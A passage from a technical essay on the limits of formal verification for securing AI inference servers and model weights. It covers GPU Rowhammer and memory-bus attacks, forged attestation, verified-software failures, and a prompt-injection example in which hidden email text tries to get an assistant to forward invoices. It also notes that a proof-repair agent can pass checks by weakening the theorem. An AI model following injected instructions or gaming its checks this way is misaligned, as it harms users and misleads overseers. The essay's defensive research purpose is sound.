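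The proof is possible in principle but still needs a hardware model. According to Sison (2026), it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so someone also has to show that real processors satisfy that contract. Even a finished proof would cover only the separation of programs that take turns on a processor, not the GPU or users whose requests share one engine.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

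Proofs about programs normally assume that a read from memory returns the last value written there. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row of a chip can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until some bits flip.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attack produced only eight bit flips, but one can be enough to ruin a model. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight changes its value from 0.5 to 32,768. Single flips reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. The attacker has to run GPU code on the same card as the victim, so someone who can only send prompts through an API cannot carry out the attack.

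TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that the attack worked with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, and that NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value.

This advice is no longer sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. Some were double and triple flips within the same 16 bytes, which ECC cannot correct. With ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error requires a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud, so an attacker who resumed after every reset could keep the card out of service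 about a quarter of the time. After enough errors, the card reports itself as defective.

Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host machine with ECC on. They assume that the IOMMU, which checks the GPU's access to the host's memory, is active. OSG, a consortium that shares computing resources for research, reports in a security notice (2026) that NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit this attack. Operators should therefore check how the IOMMU is configured as well as whether it is on. NVIDIA also recommends using its data-centre products for sensitive work and says that a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

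All the cards in these experiments use GDDR6 memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory instead, and neither paper demonstrates the attack on it.

A theorem could allow for faults by assuming that at most one bit flips in each 16 bytes before the hardware corrects it. Such a theorem would have covered GPUHammer with ECC on, but GPUThor violates that assumption. Only measurement can establish how many bits an attacker can flip in a real chip, so proof alone cannot fill this gap. Operators can reduce the risk by not letting strangers run code on the same GPU and by recomputing a sample of replies on another machine.

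### Taps on encrypted memory

Confidential virtual machines keep their data encrypted in main memory, but current server processors encrypt it deterministically. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone who can watch the memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory chips, can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

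In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built a device for under $1,000 to observe the memory bus, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that the attestation system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA GPU attestation as their own. This let them run a language model application that customers would have believed was confidential.

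Researchers recovered signing keys on an AMD server from OpenSSL code that was written to be constant-time. A proof that the code is constant-time would not have prevented this, because the proof would assume that an observer can see which memory addresses the program uses but not the encrypted data stored there.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A fix would require new hardware, since Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption through an update.

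Cost explains this omission better than any limit of formal methods. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) says resisted this class of attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel gave up that protection as it increased the supported encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the device. But the customer then has to trust the people who guard the data centre, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.

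Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestation reports without any physical device. Their attack affects AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of its processors to support SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. Each processor contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different key seed for each firmware version:

```
seed(255) = root seed
seed(v-1) = H(seed(v))       for each lower version v-1
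```

The hash function H is one-way, so someone who takes over old firmware and learns its seed should not be able to compute the seed for a newer version. Shen and Qin found a way to extract the root seed, which yields the seed for every version. An attacker with full control of the host's software could then produce a valid report for firmware that the machine is not running. AMD acknowledged the flaw that let Shen and Qin run their own firmware and published a security brief in May 2026.

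Symbolic proofs of attestation protocols assume that the hardware key stays secret, so neither attack contradicts them. To justify the assumption, someone would have to verify the firmware and circuits that guard the key. Shen and Qin describe both as proprietary black boxes, so outsiders cannot model them.

### Python and closed libraries

Most inference engines are largely written in Python, which has no precise official definition. In practice, its standard implementation, CPython, defines the language. A proof about a Python engine therefore needs a formal model of CPython or of the part the engine uses.

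In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (November 2026) published 613,318 lines of Lean that AI agents had written to model CPython's code. For each function, the agents copied the code into Lean line by line, compared the copy with real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and proved a theorem about the copy. An agent that had not worked on the function then reviewed the result for faults.

The reviewers have accepted 4,071 functions, and the work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but ordinary Python code can use about 55 of them to crash Python or corrupt its memory. A Python program can therefore violate memory safety without calling any third-party library.

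In the first attempt, the agents proved something about every function, but fewer than half of those checked passed a later review. Many theorems were true but useless, such as "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero", which also holds for a function that always crashes. The reviewers now ask whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. Even a useful theorem can be false of real Python. For example, the copy of Python's JSON encoder assumed that every memory request succeeds.

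The accepted work covers 16 percent of CPython:

| Part of CPython | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Grammar rules | 100% |
| Built-in types | 35% |
| Parser | 31% |
| Modules written in C | 19% |
| Interpreter core | 10% |
| Standard library | 9% |

This is still far from a proof about vLLM. The interpreter core, which runs every Python program, is among the least complete parts. The theorems are about Lean copies of the C code, and testing is the only evidence that the copies match it. Someone would still have to combine the models of individual functions into a definition of how a whole program runs, then use that definition to prove something about vLLM's code. The proof would also need models of the compiled libraries that vLLM calls.

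The obstacle to verifying open-source code is the effort required, which AI agents are quickly reducing. For closed code, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, outsiders can only state what a library should do and assume that it does. Writing a new engine in a language designed for verification is probably easier than verifying an existing one in Python, but the new engine may still need some Python. Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti's engine in Rust, yet it still calls its GPU kernels through Python.

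### Harmful replies from a correct server

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Both attacks can succeed on a server that works perfectly. The parser reads the request correctly, the cache returns the right values, and the GPU kernels correctly compute a harmful reply from the model's weights.

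A proof that the server never returns harmful replies would need a specification of which replies are acceptable for every possible prompt, and no accepted specification of this kind exists. A person can apply the rule "Never help anyone make a weapon" in most cases, but a proof checker needs an exact rule, and the same chemistry may belong in both a textbook and a plan for an attack. Engineers could usefully prove that every reply passes through a safety filter before it leaves the server, but this would not show that the filter judges replies correctly.

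Engineers can, however, prove limits on what the server does with the model's text. Many models can request actions, such as sending an email or running a program, which ordinary software then carries out. The theorem can treat the model as completely untrusted:

```
for every sequence of tokens the model may produce:
    if    the server carries out action a for user u
    then  the policy allows u to take action a
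```

Suppose a model reads a user's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward all invoices to a stranger. If the policy allows email only to addresses the user has approved, the server blocks the forwarded invoices, however persuasive the hidden text is. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still holds after the developer releases a new model.

The model can still misuse the actions the policy allows. It could send the invoices to the wrong approved address, or give the user false information about them. A stricter policy could require the user to confirm any message the model writes after reading outside text. This would block more attacks but make the assistant less convenient, and the user might confirm messages without reading them.

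### Stolen credentials and insiders

An access rule identifies people by their accounts. If an attacker steals an engineer's password and security token, a server that enforces the rule correctly will still accept the attacker's requests. A proof can show that only accounts in a certain group can read the weights, but not who is using those accounts.

Insiders are a further problem because their jobs may require them to change the system. An engineer may be authorized to install a new engine, add an approved measurement to the key server or raise the limit on outgoing data. Each change can comply with every rule and still make a theft possible. A theorem about the old engine does not apply to the new one. An insider who can edit the specification can also weaken it until a harmful program satisfies it.

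Rules that require several people to approve a change can help, and engineers can prove that the software enforces them:

```
if    program P receives the key to the weights
then  two different accounts have approved P
```

The proof must cover changes to the approval rule, or one administrator could reduce the required number of approvals from two to one. It must also cover account creation and recovery, because an administrator who can create a second account or reset a colleague's password can supply both approvals. Even then, the theorem cannot show that the two account holders are independent or that they read the code before approving it.

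## The cost of proofs, and how verified software has failed

Engineers used to leave software unproved mainly because proofs took so much labour. The usual example is the seL4 kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. The kernel's developers estimated that they could repeat the work in 8 person-years, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay that predates the largest AI-written proofs.

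### What a proof costs

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel with AI agents in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. For Anthropic and Theorem's work on open-source libraries, Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles (2026) reports a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. At about 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would total roughly 143 million lines, which is much closer to Smith's figure.

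| Project | Code | Proof | Time or labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Vosti's engine | 14,043 lines, with 876 lines of specification | 64,952 lines | Verus checks the proof in 53 seconds |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 123 libraries | About 180 million lines | Claude wrote the proofs |
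| libsignal | Arm machine code | 6.5 million lines | AI agents wrote the proofs |

Line counts are a poor guide to how difficult a proof is. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 and fewer than 5 for Vosti. It includes many steps that Verus would leave to its SMT solver, and it covers the kernel's 8,725 machine instructions one by one. Its length matters little because nobody has to read it.

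Paraskevopoulou had Claude write a proof of about 6,000 lines for one stage of a compiler, which took 94.5 hours. Human experts had earlier spent several months on a similar proof of 4,200 lines. Claude used the experts' proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK and met 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but the proofs did not catch several critical defects.

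People still do most of the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework and worked closely on its intermediate layers and specifications. Their prompts to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues divided the work on libsignal similarly, with people guiding the specifications and agents finding the proofs on their own.

### How effort grows with the size of a program

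The essay on cyber resilience collects the limited evidence on larger programs and concludes that proof effort grows with the square of code size. Taking seL4 as the reference, with its size rounded to 10,000 lines, it uses this rule:

```
person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)^2 / speed-up from AI
```

If proof effort grows with the square of code size, verifying vLLM's 146,000 lines would take about 4,300 person-years without AI, or 43 if AI made the work a hundred times faster. A likely reason for the quadratic growth is that in a tightly connected program, each new function has to preserve the invariants of all the others.

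The rule is based on one project. The essay's forecast that a speed-up of 3 to 10 times was most plausible over the next few years now looks too cautious. By the rule, a kernel the size of xv6 would take about 9 person-years without AI. If the paper's two authors worked full time for 102 days, they spent about 0.6 person-years, roughly 16 times less, and their kernel was multicore, which is harder to verify. It is not yet clear whether effort still grows with the square of code size when agents write the proofs.

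If proof effort grows with the square of program size, dividing a program into ten equal parts reduces the effort to 10 × (1/10)^2, or a tenth, provided the interfaces are simple enough that engineers can prove each part separately. Under the same assumption, verifying GIFT's 5,600-line monitor would take about 1/680 of the effort of verifying vLLM.

### Keeping a proof up to date

vLLM went from version 0.14.1 early in 2026 to 0.28.0, the version that Qin and colleagues tested, by September. That is a new minor version every two to three weeks. A verification project as long as the xv6 one would have finished about six versions behind.

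Proof repair means adapting an existing proof to changed code instead of starting again. The difficulty depends on what changed. For example, if a developer changes which unused page Vosti evicts first, the old proof should need little or no repair, because the cache invariant, that every stored value equals the recomputed value f_KV(W, tokens, p), holds whichever childless page the engine picks.

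Adding support for adapters takes more work. The correct value also depends on the adapter, so the engineer has to redefine the reference function as f_KV(W, adapter, tokens, p) and repair every lemma about storing, finding and sharing pages. This is tedious but mostly mechanical, so it suits AI agents.

A third developer might compress cached values whenever memory runs short. A stored value would then depend on how busy the server had been, and the same prompt could produce different logits on different days. The proof could not be repaired, because the theorem would be false for the new program. Someone would have to choose between the compression and the guarantee.

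An agent told to make the proof pass can do so by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption, so the agent that repairs proofs should not have permission to edit the specification. Proofs should also be quick to check, because engineers can run a 53-second check on every change but will be tempted to skip one that takes hours.

### Existing code, a rewrite or a small core

Verifying existing code lets users keep the software they have. Nobody designed xv6 for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little beyond fixing the 11 bugs they found. However, someone then has to update the proof whenever the program's developers change the code.

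Rewriting code in another language can make proofs easier, but the new version may behave differently from the original. The company Runtime Verification rewrote some C code in Rust and fed the same inputs to both versions. After one correction, the outputs agreed in all 54,019 runs. An earlier mismatch had led the engineers to a defect in the C code, which calculated an image's size by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height, then dividing by 8. The product has to fit in 32 bits, but for an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, it is 2^32. That wraps to 0, so the calculated size is 0 instead of 512 mebibytes.

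Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that derives the specification for a Rocq-to-Lean translation from the original program, which the translation must match. Developers don't have to write the specification by hand, but a faithful translation also preserves any mistakes in the original. People may also not adopt the new version. According to the essay on cyber resilience, researchers developed miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, over ten years, but few projects use it. Its programming interface differs from that of OpenSSL, which is popular, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it.

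The remaining choice is to prove a small core that rarely changes, such as the loader that decrypts the weights or the gateway that limits outgoing data. The engine can then change every two weeks without affecting the proof. This is the most practical choice for an operator who depends on vLLM, though it protects only what the core controls. For example, a verified gateway can slow the theft of weights but can't stop the engine from mixing up two users' replies.

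### Bugs around a verified compression library

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude then attacked the remaining code with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

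In 105.8 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps to 23, and the program then tries to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this.

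Claude also crashed the program with a small ZIP file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything, tried to reserve that much memory. The round-trip theorem could not have ruled out the crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any bytes.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

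Cryspen develops open-source cryptographic libraries and has proved parts of them correct. On 5 February 2026, the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in these libraries. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that bugs usually appear in the unverified code around a verified core. The older library HACL*, for example, has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code plus 1,800 lines of supporting C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the supporting code.

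Bhargavan described two recent bugs in the newer library, libcrux, in the same terms. One was in a fallback for processors that lack certain instructions, and the other was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. According to the article, nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* responded with three. They all concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to d bits and later expands them. The standard and Cryspen's specification expand a number x differently:

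```
standard:        (3329 × x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d      rounded down
specification:   (3329 × x + 1664) / 2^d         rounded down
```

For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software states that the two disagree on every input for each d it lists. This is a slight exaggeration, because both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0. In the second bug, the specification adds a polynomial in a transformed representation to polynomials in the ordinary one, which is like adding a sound's frequencies to its waveform.

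The Rust code followed the standard in both cases, so these mistakes did not give users wrong results. But the code and the specification computed different things, so no valid proof could have shown that they matched. Cryspen's build system had accepted the relevant module without checking its proof.

The third bug was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The build system skipped the proofs of slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the full check. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as proved correct.

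Bhargavan's claim about the verified code is defensible if read narrowly, because none of the three mistakes made the running code wrong and nobody had verified these modules. But a customer who read the status page would have believed they were verified. Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified. If Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, that was not true of these modules.

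Symbolic Software also complains that the reply ignored more serious flaws. One was a 32-bit message counter that could wrap to zero, causing the program to reuse a value that must never repeat under the same key. The firm says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them four days later.

### What SP1 Hypercube's theorems assumed

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the system's handling of 62 RISC-V instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62.

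One of the other 11 is JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to a new address. The processor adds two numbers and sets the last bit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1,001 should send the program to address 1,000. SP1 did not set the bit to zero, so its check that the address is divisible by 4 failed and the system crashed.

The theorem about JALR was true despite the bug, because it assumed that the original sum was divisible by 4. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove this assumption, but the RISC-V standard permits other sums, although compilers almost never produce them. An official set of RISC-V tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0. An attacker might have used the bug to stop the service, but not to obtain a proof of a false result.

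Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem and judge its assumptions. In the theorem for an instruction that compares two numbers, a copying mistake had added the impossible condition that a certain cell contains both 0 and 1, so the theorem was true but covered no cases. The implementation was correct, but the proof would still have passed if a programmer had later broken it.

Four other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one byte. Those four theorems and two others about loading also contained unfinished steps. The last three instructions had no theorem.

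| Failure | Type | Was the running code wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in Lean's runtime | False assumption | Yes |
| Crash in lean-zip's archive parser | Unproved part | Yes |
| libcrux's fallback and wrapper | Unproved part | Yes |
| ML-KEM's rounding and missing transformation | Wrong specification | No |
| Lemma about 12-bit numbers | Unproved part, listed as proved | No |
| SP1's jump instruction | False assumption | Yes |
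| SP1's comparison instruction | False assumption, since the conditions contradict each other | No |
| SP1's two-byte and four-byte loads | Wrong specification and unfinished proof | Gunton reports no error |

### Whether the difficulty has moved to specifications

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that engineers could verify much more software if proofs took less work. AI also increases the need for verification, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that AI writes. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case for security, arguing that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds a commercial reason. Once writing a program takes almost no time, the remaining gains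 come from making sure it is correct.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two engineers at Runtime Verification, accept much of this but think the bottleneck has moved. In *The proof is in the spec*, they discuss a report from the head of Claude Code, who had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the package is correct, because the model may have formalised something other than the real program.

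In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and it returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that first described Etcd's algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real software.

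A formal statement can also fail to express what a person meant. One test gave an AI system the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. SP1's comparison theorem had the same defect, which suggests that people make this mistake too. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 percent of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

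Keles argues that anyone can check a bug report by rerunning it, but a claim about all inputs depends on definitions and models that few people will read. When a proof took years, its author's reputation gave some assurance that the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, so reputation no longer helps much. Keles wants people to stop using that phrase and state which properties of which program they have proved.

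Kleppmann also expects specifications to become the main difficulty, so the two sides disagree mainly about how serious it is. Reading a specification is much less work than reading the program if the specification is much shorter. Vosti's has 876 lines, about a sixteenth of the engine's code. For libsignal, a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines, which is a lot to review even though the proofs are 250 times longer. Even a short specification may not be read carefully. The contradictory conditions in SP1's theorem were visible in public code for months.

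The difficulty is smallest when a theorem needs almost no specification, such as a theorem that a program doesn't crash, or when a published standard already exists, as it does for ML-KEM.

### Checks that catch these mistakes

Someone who did not write the specification should read it, along with every assumption. Hicks's audit shows that an AI agent can do much of this reading when given a known mistake as an example. An automated check can also reject unfinished proofs and compare every unproved statement with an approved list. Gunton recommends rebuilding the proofs whenever the relevant code changes, and recording which version of the program and of the standard they cover. Either practice would have exposed gaps like those in libcrux, if the build also checked the slow modules. Gunton also prefers a few theorems about the whole system to dozens about its parts, because a reader can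 more easily tell what they guarantee.

For each theorem, engineers should find at least one realistic input that meets all its conditions. An SMT solver can often do this search automatically. No input could meet the conditions of the theorem for SP1's comparison instruction, because they required a cell to contain both 0 and 1.

Engineers can test whether a theorem is strong enough by planting a bug in the program and confirming that the proof fails. If an engineer reversed SP1's comparison instruction and the proof still passed, the theorem would be too weak. Engineers can also give the specification a wrong output and check that the specification rejects it.

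Specifications and assumptions also need ordinary tests. An engineer who ran Cryspen's rounding formula on 0 with d = 1 would have got 832 and found the mistake at once. Tolmach and Klaus recommend compiling a formal model into a program where possible, then running it and the real software on the same generated inputs. The tests have to cover every type of processor customers use. Bhargavan introduced the bug in libcrux's fallback code and missed it because the computers used for testing never ran that code.

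Engineers can test some assumptions while the server is running. Vosti, for example, could check a sample of requests for the infinite values that its proof assumes never occur, and report any it finds.
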